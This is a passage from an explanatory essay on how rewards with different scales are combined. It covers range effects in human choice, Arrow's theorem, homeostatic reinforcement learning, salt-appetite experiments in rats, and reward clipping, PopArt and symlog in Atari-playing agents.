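*Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) tested the two theories with real products. Each of 150 people made 18 choices, each time picking a better version of a product, a cheaper version, or neither. The 20 products included coffee, luggage and Bluetooth speakers, and a random draw turned some choices into actual purchases. People also reported what each version was worth to them, which gave Somerville a measure of quality in dollars.

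Suppose someone values the better version at $50 and the cheaper one at $25. The better version costs $60 and the cheaper one $28, so neither is worth buying. If the better version's price rises to $100, an ordinary shopper still buys nothing. But the range of prices, which starts at zero because buying nothing is free, has grown from $60 to $100. To a relative thinker, $28 now seems like less money, and the cheaper version may look worth buying. A focuser would focus even more on price and become less likely to buy.

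Somerville found what relative thinking predicts. When one version was too expensive to be worth buying, raising its price further led more people to buy the other version. Raising both prices by the same amount led people to switch from the cheaper version to the better one, because the gap between the prices seemed smaller within a wider range. On average, adding a seemingly irrelevant option increased what people were willing to pay by about 17%.

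In the model Somerville fit to these choices, an attribute's weight is its range raised to the power γ. A γ of 0 means ranges have no effect, −1 gives range normalization, and positive values mean focusing. Somerville's supplement reports an average γ of about −0.3, with negative estimates for roughly three-quarters of the participants. With γ at −0.3, the shopper in the example would pay up to $26.40 for the cheaper version when the better one costs $60, and up to $30.80 when it costs $100. People adjusted to the range, but much less than full normalization would require.

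People might also take a high price as a sign of quality. Allowing for this reduced the estimate only to −0.24, and the effect of price on perceived quality was small and not statistically significant. The scale depended mostly on the current options, with the price range in the previous choice having about 7% of the influence.

### When wider ranges attract attention

Later evidence is less favorable to relative thinking. Bushong and colleagues had supported their theory with an experiment in which people ranked four work contracts. *Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 1,603 people on an online platform. Two of the contracts were the same for everyone and paid £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images and £2.70 for 12. The other two, one clearly the best and one clearly the worst, widened either the range of pay or the range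 of work without changing the average of either.

The lighter contract's advantage is less work, so relative thinking predicts that fewer people will prefer it when the range of work is wide, and focusing predicts that more will. Half of the participants saw contracts with two additional kinds of task, making four attributes in total. The researchers later showed the two-attribute contracts to another 802 people and offered them a small bonus for deciding within 30 seconds. The table shows how many people preferred the lighter contract.

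| Contracts | Wide range of work | Wide range of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% |
| Four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% |
| Two attributes, with time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% |

With two attributes and no time pressure, the range had no detectable effect. With four attributes or time pressure, the results supported focusing. Bushong and colleagues had found a difference of about 10 percentage points in the other direction. Their participants came from a different platform, did more work per contract and decided faster. Bondi and colleagues don't think the faster decisions explain the disagreement, because time pressure increased focusing in their own experiment.

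Both tendencies could operate at once. Bushong and colleagues had already suggested that focusing might dominate when there are many attributes. Bondi and colleagues propose multiplying two weights, one that rises with the range as attention shifts and one that falls as the range grows and differences seem smaller. *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns* similarly extends Soltani and colleagues' model by combining rescaled neural responses with attribute weights that attention can change.

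It is therefore uncertain whether a wider range raises or lowers an attribute's weight in people's choices, especially when there are more than two attributes, as in many composite rewards. When a program range-normalizes each component of a reward, however, a wider range always lowers that component's effective weight.

### Why a better formula won't help

Under fairly general assumptions, no rescaling rule can put unlike components on one scale without letting irrelevant options affect the result. This follows from a theorem in social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved the original version in 1951, and INET's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators*, an essay on collective choice, lists its conditions. Arrow assumed that each person only ranks the alternatives. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the conclusion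 still holds when people report how strongly they prefer one alternative to another, as long as nobody can compare the units of different people's reports.

The theorem applies to a composite reward if each component takes the place of a person and each answer the place of an alternative. With at least two components and three answers, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a complete and consistent ranking of the answers, whatever their scores.
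- If every component scores answer A above answer B, the rule ranks A above B.
- The ranking of A and B depends only on the scores of A and B (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single component settles every comparison in which it prefers one answer to another.
- The components have no common unit. Multiplying all of one component's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes the ranking.

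Sen's extension follows from how a rule compares two answers using only their scores. Suppose A scores 3 for correctness and B scores 0. If the unit is arbitrary, these scores mean the same as 300 and 0, or 0.01 and 0. The size of the gap carries no information, so the scores show only that A ranks higher on correctness. The rule can therefore use only each component's ranking, which is the situation Arrow studied.

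Majority voting shows how such rules fail. Suppose one component ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three components then put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Arrow proved that every other rule based on such rankings also breaks at least one of the conditions.

A third answer, C, supplies the missing information about size. If C scores −6 for correctness, the gap between A and B is a third of the range, whatever the unit. Range normalization uses this kind of information, and standardization uses a similar kind. But this means that changing C can change the ranking of A and B. The reversal in the decoy example therefore results from taking the unit from the other options, and a different formula of the same kind can't remove it.

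The theorem does not apply to fixed exchange rates, because they violate the last condition. If an engineer decides that one point of correctness is worth two points of format, and uses that rate for every set of answers, the weighted sum meets all the other conditions. The difference between the totals of A and B depends only on their own scores, and the zero points can be arbitrary because subtracting one total from the other cancels them. However, someone has to justify the rate and change it if a scoring program starts to report format out of 100 instead of 1.

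Another way to keep the ranking from depending on the components' units is to multiply the components. A change of unit then multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. This works only when every score is positive and zero has a real meaning, such as no water at all.

### Equal ranges or equal variances

Some philosophers and economists recommend rescaling as a fair way to combine preferences that have no common unit. In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens defended relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1, then adds up everyone's scores. Nobody can gain influence by reporting larger numbers, because each person's scores cover the same range.

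This gives up full independence. Dhillon and Mertens replace it with a weaker condition, under which a new alternative has no effect if everyone values it the same as some lottery over the existing ones. In the apartment example, an option worth (1.5, 1.5) meets this condition, since an even chance of (2, 1) or (1, 2) is worth the same. The decoy at (2, 0) does not, so it can still break the tie. Rescaling also discards differences in how much is at stake. Someone whose life depends on the decision and someone with a mild preference both have scores from 0 to 1.

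William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord considered a related problem, in which a person is unsure which of several ethical theories is true and the theories measure value in different units. They recommend rescaling each theory's values to have the same variance across the options, which is called variance normalization, then weighting each theory by how likely the person thinks it is to be true. They argue that equalizing the variance comes closest to giving the theories equal influence.

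Variance is less sensitive than range to a single extreme option. Suppose a component gives 50 options a score of 0 and another 50 a score of 1. Adding one option that scores −100 makes the range 101 times as wide but the standard deviation only about 20 times as large, so the component loses less influence under variance normalization. But variance depends on how many options there are of each kind. If one option scores 0 and another 10, the standard deviation is 5. Adding eight more options that score 0 reduces it to 3 and increases the effective weight of each point by two-thirds, although the range stays the same. Variance normalization also violates independence, and in the apartment example it favors (2, 1) once the decoy appears.

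Either method could avoid this problem by calculating the scale once from a broad set of possible options and using it for every decision. The set's ranges or variances would then act as fixed exchange rates between attributes, and the result would depend on who chose the set and what they included.

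## Rewards that depend on bodily need

A fixed exchange rate between goods avoids the errors described in the last section, but it would serve an animal badly. Water is worth far more to a dehydrated animal than to one that has just drunk. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives similar examples: warmth is more rewarding to someone who is cold, and seawater, normally unpleasant, becomes rewarding to an animal short of sodium. This dependence on bodily state is called alliesthesia.

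Bodily need should change the exchange rate between goods, whereas range adaptation should leave it unchanged, as it did for the monkeys choosing between juices. Range adaptation scales value to the rewards on offer, while bodily need scales it to the distance between the body's current state and a set point that matters for survival, such as the right concentration of salt in the blood. If an animal corrected for thirst as thoroughly as the monkeys corrected for range, it would value water no more when dehydrated than at any other time.

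Set points also suggest where rewards come from. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that a program playing a video game receives its score as a number, whereas an animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of food or a feeling of warmth, and has to work out their value itself.

### Reward as a reduction in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body as a list of regulated quantities, such as glucose and temperature. An animal's drive is its distance from the set points:

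$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$$

Here h_i is the current level of a quantity, h_i* is its set point, and n and m are constants that shape the curve. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the sum of the squared deficits. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 1 unit short of salt, so its drive is 16 + 1 = 17. One unit of water reduces the water term from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. One unit of salt reduces the salt term from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. Water is therefore worth seven times as much as salt at first. The next two units of water are worth 5 and 3, after which both deficits are 1 and the two goods are worth the same. The effective weights on water and salt change as the animal drinks, so no one has to adjust them.

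If the animal takes a second unit of salt, it ends up 1 unit above the set point. The salt term rises from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1. A single large helping can also overshoot the set point, as the table shows.

| Units taken at once | Reward with a deficit of 4 | Reward with a deficit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | −8 |
| 8 | 0 | −48 |

Unlike a saturating reward, which only levels off, this one eventually falls, so excess is harmful. Keramati and Gutkin list this upside-down U as a prediction that distinguishes their theory from models that multiply the size of a reward by the level of need.

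Keramati and Gutkin prefer n greater than m and m greater than 1, because a large unmet need then reduces the reward from meeting other needs. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the unit of salt is worth 1 if the animal has enough water but only about 0.03 if it is 4 units short. The simpler squared version lacks this effect because it treats each need separately. As evidence, they cite findings that hunger inhibits sexual behavior and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

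### Why the animal should discount the future

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that it discounts the future. Discounting means multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is less than 1. For any path that ends at the set points, the discounted rewards add up to

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

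The starting drive, D(H₀), is fixed, so the only way to increase the total reward is to reduce the discounted sum of later drives.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the last term disappears. Every path to the set points then gives the same total reward, however dangerous it is. An animal in perfect balance could let its water deficit grow to 4, losing 16 in reward, and then drink to gain the 16 back. Discounting makes the total negative because the loss comes before the gain.

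The theory also explains some actions that move the body away from its set point. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats received alcohol after a distinctive cue every day, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue then appeared without alcohol, their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learns the same response because it reduces the total deviation from the set point.

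### When taste is a poor guide

Food takes time to digest, so an animal can't wait for its drive to fall before learning that eating was worthwhile. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the benefit from taste and smell. This would explain why thirsty animals in a 1969 experiment learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths but not one that put the same amount directly into their stomachs. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. But the proof above holds only if these estimates are right on average.

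Very tasty food may also make an animal eat more than it needs. Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a bonus, T, that doesn't depend on need. When deficits are squared and each portion has size K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). If each bite supplies 1 unit and carries a bonus of 4, an animal already at its set point gains 3 from the next bite and 1 from the one after. A third bite would bring a net loss of 1, so the animal stops 2 units above its set point.

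Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards tied to a quantity the body regulates, which leaves out novelty and company. They also assume that set points are fixed. Some physiologists doubt that the body stores a target weight and think that weight stays stable because opposing influences balance out. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the same mathematics can describe both cases.

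### Rats and the salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested what happens when a need arises for the first time. Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube would squirt water three times as salty as seawater into their mouths, which they found disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats could not affect what they received. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

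The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs, furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, which produce the bodily signals of severe salt deficiency. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt, so this state was new to them. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change. More than 80% of the rats also licked their lips or paws, as rats do when something tastes good, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new state.

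Later tests confirmed that the drugs had created an appetite for salt. The rats drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution overnight, compared with less than 3 ml normally. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, even though they had not tasted the very salty solution again.

Robinson and Berridge note that learning to like the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive. That could have strengthened their response, but it doesn't explain why they approached the salt lever and ignored the third one.

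The result may not extend to every kind of behavior. In some earlier experiments, rats that had learned an action that produced salt did not perform it more when salt-deprived until they had tasted salt in that state. Robinson and Berridge think the results differ because their rats were responding to a distinctive cue and did not have to choose an action based on how good its outcome had been.

### What a single stored value leaves out

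The learning rule from the section on people and symbols stores one number for each option and changes it only after an outcome. A rat using that rule might have stored a value of −5 for the salt lever. Nothing had happened since training to change that number, so the rat would have stayed away from the lever until it tasted salt again and found it good.

Multiplying the stored value by the level of need doesn't help, because a larger need would turn −5 into −10 or −50. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) also allows the body's state to add to the stored value, which can turn a negative number positive. But a rat that stored only −5 couldn't tell whether the outcome was salt, a bitter taste or an electric shock, so it would have no basis for raising only the salt lever's value.

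A learner that also took hunger, thirst and salt level as inputs could store a separate value for each bodily state. This works for states the animal has experienced, but these rats had never been short of salt.

The animal must therefore have stored something about salt itself, but researchers disagree about what. A model-based learner stores which events lead to which outcomes and works out the value of those outcomes when it needs to. A model-free learner stores estimates of long-term value that it updates with experience, without keeping a record of the events behind them.

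Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue for a model-based explanation, in which the lever brings to mind the taste of salt and the brain evaluates that taste according to the body's present state. This requires more than memory, since the rats remembered strong salt only as disgusting. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that nobody has worked out a full algorithm for this step. They cite evidence that rats without a neocortex can still revalue cues for salt, so the process probably doesn't require elaborate planning. It may need only a direct link from the lever to the sensation of saltiness.

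### One value for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a model-free explanation. Their learner divides reward into types, such as food, water and salt, and learns a separate value function for each. A value function gives the total discounted reward to expect from each situation onward. Each type has its own prediction error:

$$\delta_i = r_i(x) + \gamma V_i(x') - V_i(x)$$

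where x is the current situation and x′ is the next one. The learner combines the values only when it has to choose, using weights that reflect its current needs:

$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i V_i(x)$$

Suppose the salt lever predicts 1 unit of salt and the sugar lever 1 unit of sugar. With weights of −5 for salt and 5 for sugar, the levers are worth −5 and 5. If the body runs short of salt and the salt weight becomes 5, the salt lever is immediately worth 5. The sugar lever keeps its value because it doesn't predict salt.

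In simulations of the experiment, this model reproduced the rats' sudden approach, while a learner with a single value function continued to avoid the lever. But Millidge and colleagues had to assume that rats track salt separately from birth and that the salt weight changes sign when the body runs short of salt. They suggest that the hypothalamus, which monitors the body's state, could set each weight in proportion to the gap between the current level and the set point. This is plausible for salt, but it means that evolution has already supplied much of the mechanism.

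The two explanations are similar in that both require the animal to remember that the lever goes with salt. In the model-based account it remembers which event comes next, and in the reward-bases account it remembers how much salt to expect in total. When a lever leads straight to a squirt of salt, these predictions are the same. A longer sequence could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a rat learns that a light leads to a tone and the tone leads to salt, and then learns that the tone no longer leads to salt. A model-based rat should lose interest in the light immediately, whereas a rat with stored totals would need to experience the light again first.

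Millidge and colleagues also argue that homeostatic reinforcement learning can't explain the salt result because it learns one overall value, which changes only with experience. That is true of the simplest version, but Keramati and Gutkin also describe one that learns how much of each nutrient an action will bring and calculates the reduction in drive when it chooses. If this version had learned that the lever predicts salt, it should revalue the lever just as quickly.

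Weighted sums handle overshoot less well. Keramati and Gutkin show that multiplying an outcome by the level of need is a linear approximation to their reward. With squared deficits, the weight is twice the deficit, so salt has a weight of 2 for an animal that is 1 unit short. The approximate reward for four units of salt is then 8, but the true reward is −8. The approximation is good for small portions if the animal updates its weights as it eats, but it can't show that one large portion is too much.

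### When the sum is exact

The weighted sum gives the correct total value only if the policy, the rule for what to do in each situation, is fixed. Millidge states this condition in a blog post, *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, which also considers giving AI systems set points of this kind. With a fixed policy, the same sequence of events produces all the separate rewards, so adding the rewards before or after calculating their expected totals makes no difference. Every reward must also have the same discount rate, and the weights must stay constant over the period the values cover.

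When needs change, however, the animal will usually want to behave differently. Suppose a thirsty animal can enter one of two rooms. The left room has a drink and ten food pellets, but the animal can take either the drink or the pellets, and it always takes the drink. The right room has a single pellet. The animal learns a food value of 0 for the left room and 1 for the right. If it then becomes hungry instead of thirsty, the weighted sum favors the right room, so the animal gets one pellet when it could have had ten. The left room's food value of 0 was correct only while the animal always chose the drink there.

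The salt experiment avoids this problem because the rats received the liquid whatever they did. The problem could arise in another simulation by Millidge and colleagues, in which an agent searched a room of 36 squares for whichever of three objects was currently valuable. The agent with separate values adapted much faster than one with a single value function, but still needed some retraining each time the valuable object changed. Millidge and colleagues attribute this need to limited experience, though the change in policy may also have contributed.

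In the same task, the separate values performed about as well as an older method, the successor representation, which stores how often each situation leads to every other. That method needed 1,296 numbers for this room, while the separate values needed 108. The separate values need fewer numbers because the agent tracks only kinds of reward chosen in advance, so it cannot adapt immediately to a kind it has never tracked.

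### What dopamine neurons signal

If the brain learns several values at once, the dopamine neurons that carry prediction errors might differ in which rewards they respond to. Millidge and colleagues looked for such differences in recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted juice or banana. All 19 responded more to pictures that predicted more valuable rewards. In 7, the effect of value also depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. One neuron fired less than usual for the larger portion of banana, the monkey's second-favorite reward. Most of the neurons responded to both rewards. The researchers call the result preliminary.

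The brain could learn a separate value for each reward even if individual neurons carry mixed signals. In a simulation by the same group, neurons with random mixtures of prediction errors trained a network to give the right value for each reward under different needs. But this makes the theory harder to test, because it is compatible with both specialized and mixed neurons. The clearest evidence of specialization comes from fruit flies, in which different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events.

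*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reports that many individual dopamine neurons in mice responded to cues for both food and water, and responded more strongly when the cue predicted what the mouse needed. In hungry mice, the average peak response across 84 neurons was 1.48 standard deviations for the food cue and 0.51 for the water cue. This is evidence against a strict division into food neurons and water neurons. The difference does not require separate value functions, because food is worth more to a hungry mouse, and a single prediction error based on overall value would show the same difference. Similarly, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses Keramati and Gutkin's theory, which has a single reward, to explain how dopamine responses to salt change with need.

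Dopamine neurons also differ in ways unrelated to kinds of reward. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* notes that some respond to striking stimuli or events unrelated to reward, though these neurons often carry a reward prediction error too. The neurons described earlier, which rescale their responses to the range of rewards, are another source of variation. Varied signals are therefore weak evidence that the brain keeps a separate value for each need.

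The recordings also do not show that dopamine causes the change in behavior. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons' response to the taste of salt depended on the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main areas these neurons send dopamine to, had no effect on the appetite for salt. Dopamine could still act elsewhere, or matter for learning about salt but not for wanting it.

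### Is one reward enough?

AI researchers have argued over whether a single number can serve as the reward for an intelligent system. In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize a scalar reward, a single number at each moment. In "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that both natural and artificial intelligence need a vector, a list of separate rewards.

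Both sides appeal to biology. Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose reward might be to survive as long as possible, to reproduce or to minimize pain. Pursuing any one of these goals would require many abilities, such as perceiving, remembering and planning. The researchers accept that animals and machines can have several objectives but think a scalar can represent a weighted combination of them. They regard methods designed for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases.

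Vamplew and colleagues note that evolution selects for reproductive success, but a squirrel need not represent that goal. It has hunger, thirst, pain and sexual desire, and different drives dominate at different times. Even salt regulation uses separate signals from the tongue, the gut and the blood. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger can't share one reward signal because pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. That conclusion is doubtful, since a combined signal could give pain a large weight at once and increase the weight on food slowly.

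Their mathematical objection is stronger, but it applies only to weighted sums, not to all scalars. Suppose an animal is 10 units short of both food and water, and can have 10 units of food, 10 units of water, or 4 units of each. No pair of fixed positive weights makes the balanced option best. With equal weights of 1, it scores 8 and the others score 10. Keramati and Gutkin's reward is also a single number, but if it is calculated as the drop in the sum of squared deficits, the balanced option scores 128 and the others score 100. Vamplew and colleagues add that no scalar can represent certain preferences, such as a strict priority under which no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another.

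They also argue that an agent that observes only a total reward has no basis for adapting when its goals change, whereas one that learns about each component can adapt almost immediately. The salt experiment supports this, because a rat that had kept only the total would have avoided the lever. But the experiment doesn't show that the reward itself must be a vector, because a learner with a single reward could also have approached the lever if it had learned separately that the lever predicts salt and could work out what salt would do for its body.

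## Game-playing agents with rewards of different sizes

A program that learns to play a video game receives changes in the score as its reward, but each game awards points differently. In Pong, the score changes by 1 at a time, whereas catching one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. These differences in scale were a problem for researchers who wanted the same learning program to master dozens of Atari games.

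In these programs, a neural network predicts the return, the discounted total of future rewards. Training compares each prediction with a target, which combines the reward received with the network's estimate of what will follow. It then changes the network in proportion to the error, so large rewards produce large changes. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that the effect is stronger in the lower layers, where updates depend on both the error and the weights of the last layer. Both grow with the size of the targets, so making all the rewards 100 times larger eventually makes these updates about 10,000 times larger.

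An engineer can compensate for the size of the rewards in a single game by changing the step size, a number that multiplies every update, but no single step size works for all the games. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 57 Atari games with the original rewards, the typical size of the gradients used to compute the updates varied between games by a factor of more than a million.

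### Counting every reward as 1

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, but evaluated the program on the real scores. Their better-known 2015 program, the deep Q-network (DQN), limited rewards to the range from −1 to 1. This method, called reward clipping, let them use the same settings for every game. They acknowledged in the 2013 paper that clipping could hurt performance because the program could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

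When all of a game's rewards are at least 1, clipping changes the program's goal from earning the most points to scoring as often as possible. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the rewards in Ms. Pac-Man as 25 points for a pellet and 100 to 1,600 for a ghost. After clipping, each counts as 1. Suppose one route collects five pellets and another catches the most valuable ghost. The first earns 125 points and the second 1,600, but the clipped totals are 5 and 1, so the program learns to prefer the pellets. Each point from that ghost effectively counts 1/64 as much as a point from a pellet.

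Clipping also solves only part of the scale problem. It limits each reward but not the total, so returns remain much larger in games that give rewards often. With clipping, the typical gradients in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiment still varied by almost four orders of magnitude.

### PopArt

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed standardizing the targets without changing the rewards. A running mean and standard deviation are easy to calculate, but they change as the program improves, and each change would alter all of the network's predictions. Their method, PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"), prevents this.

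The network's last layer produces a normalized prediction, n, from the signal h that it receives from the layers below. The program then converts n into a prediction in points, v:

$$n = wh + b, \qquad v = \sigma n + \mu$$

Here w and b are the weight and bias of the last layer, and μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the targets. When a new target Y arrives, PopArt takes three steps.

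1. It updates the mean and standard deviation, where β is a small number that controls how fast they change and ν is a running average of the squared targets:

$$\mu' = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu' = (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\nu' - \mu'^2}$$

2. It adjusts the last layer so that every prediction in points stays the same:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

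3. It trains the network on the normalized target, (Y − μ′)/σ′.

Suppose w is 2, b is 1, μ is 10 and σ is 5. A game state with h = 1 has a normalized prediction of 3, which converts to 5 × 3 + 10 = 25 points. The program then starts to score more, and over many updates the mean rises to 30 and the standard deviation to 20. The second step changes w to 2 × 5/20 = 0.5 and b to (5 + 10 − 30)/20 = −0.75. The normalized prediction is now −0.25, which still converts to 20 × (−0.25) + 30 = 25 points. Without the second step, the prediction would have risen to 20 × 3 + 30 = 90 points, although the program had learned nothing new about that state.

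If the next target for this state is 70 points, and the mean and standard deviation barely move, the raw error is 45 but the normalized error is 2.25. Even a target far outside the range seen before can't produce an enormous update, because the first step includes it in the mean and standard deviation before the network trains on it. With β at 0.0001, for example, no normalized target can exceed 100.

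Van Hasselt and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether the second step matters. They trained a network to output the values of binary numbers up to 1,023, but made every thousandth example 65,535. With normalization alone, the network learned faster than with no normalization, but its errors on the small numbers rose after each large one. PopArt performed much better than both.

PopArt's rescaling resembles the downstream correction that Rustichini and colleagues proposed for monkeys choosing between juices. When the spread of targets doubles, PopArt halves the last layer's weights and doubles the multiplier σ. Similarly, the connections from offer value cells would strengthen when a juice's range widens. In both cases, the signal changes scale but the final value stays the same.

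The two corrections serve a similar function, but there is no evidence that they share a mechanism. PopArt's is an exact calculation that programmers wrote, whereas Rustichini and colleagues inferred a correction in the brain from the monkeys' stable choices. They proposed changes in the connections between neurons as one way the brain could make this correction. The origin of range adaptation is also uncertain. Brochard and Daunizeau argue that orbitofrontal neurons construct value from separate attributes, and that the adaptation may be a by-product of changes in the connections that combine those attributes.

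### Games that improved and games that got worse

To measure the effect of clipping, van Hasselt and colleagues compared an improved version of DQN that used clipping with one that used PopArt and the original rewards. They scaled the scores so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human's score. PopArt did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was 0.4 percentage points in PopArt's favor, but the mean difference was 34 points because scores on a few games improved greatly.

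In Ms. Pac-Man, the program with PopArt learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Scores also improved a great deal in Gopher and Centipede, and rose in Frostbite from below 50% of human level to nearly human level. Scores got substantially worse in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

In Time Pilot, learning from the true rewards led to a lower score than learning from clipped ones. The program with PopArt learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The program with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the difference to the discount rate, which made both programs neglect rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. Clipping helped by partly compensating for this flaw.

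Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) later compared these methods in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a different kind of agent, trained separately on each Atari game. Agents that learned from raw rewards did very poorly. Those using PopArt did much better, and those using clipping did better still overall. However, PopArt scored much higher than clipping on several games, including Centipede. The researchers suggest that how often an agent scores is a good substitute for the true goal in many Atari games, and that pursuing it may also make learning easier.

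Two agents were then tested on 28 simulated control tasks without being retuned for them. One agent used clipping along with the other standard Atari shortcuts, and the second used PopArt and other adaptive methods. The adaptive agent did much better on average. This is weak evidence against clipping in particular, because the rewards in these tasks already lay between 0 and 1, where clipping has no effect.

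### One network for 57 games

Scale matters even more when a single network learns many games at once, because the games with the largest returns dominate its training. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) addressed this by keeping a separate mean and standard deviation for each game. Their agent's critic, which predicts returns, has a separate output for each game. All the games share one policy, which chooses actions and has to identify the game from the screen.

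The policy learns from the difference between the return G and the critic's prediction, called the advantage. For game i, PopArt divides this difference by the game's standard deviation:

$$\frac{G_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i = \frac{G_i - v_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose one action earns 500 points more than expected in a game with a standard deviation of 1,000, and another earns 5 points more than expected in a game with a standard deviation of 10. Both give the policy a training signal of 0.5. PopArt preserves the critic's predictions in points but rescales the policy updates so that each game has a similar influence on the shared network.

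This rescaling does not distort choices as rescaling each attribute of an option can, because dividing every reward in Ms. Pac-Man by the same number leaves a ghost worth the same number of pellets. It changes only how much rewards in Ms. Pac-Man count relative to rewards in other games, and the agent never has to choose which game to play. But the games do compete for the network's limited capacity, and giving them similar influence treats them as equally important. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but not for an engineer who cares more about some tasks than others.

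The table shows how agents performed with and without PopArt. The Atari figures are medians across games, as a percentage of a human's score. The figures for DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional tasks, are averages with each task's score capped at 100%.

| Tasks | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| 57 Atari games, original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
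| 30 DeepMind Lab tasks | 58.4% | 72.8% |

Without clipping or PopArt, the agent learned nothing on at least half the Atari games. PopArt also helped a lot when the rewards were already clipped, which confirms that differences in how often games give rewards are a problem too. A version with separate critic outputs but no normalization did slightly worse than the original agent, so the extra outputs don't explain the improvement. When the tests started from positions that human players had reached, the scores with PopArt were somewhat lower, at 101.5% with clipping and 93.7% without.

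The running mean exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never rose above 15 in Bowling. In some games, the running statistics changed by several orders of magnitude as the agent improved. An engineer therefore could not easily have chosen suitable constants in advance.

### Compressing predictions

DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly by imagining the results of its actions, uses a fixed formula to handle predictions of different sizes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, avoid running statistics for this purpose because they make the targets shift during training. Their alternative is a function they call symlog:

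$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

It compresses large positive and negative numbers but hardly changes numbers close to zero.

| Raw value | Clipped | Symlog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 1 | 3.26 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 7.38 |

An earlier transformation, from 2018, adds a small multiple of the original number to a term based on its square root, so it compresses large numbers less. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this transformation instead of clipping.

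Symlog preserves the agent's goal, whereas clipping or a saturating reward would change it. The network learns to predict the compressed number, and the program applies the inverse function to recover the original units, so a ghost is still worth 64 pellets when the agent decides what to do.

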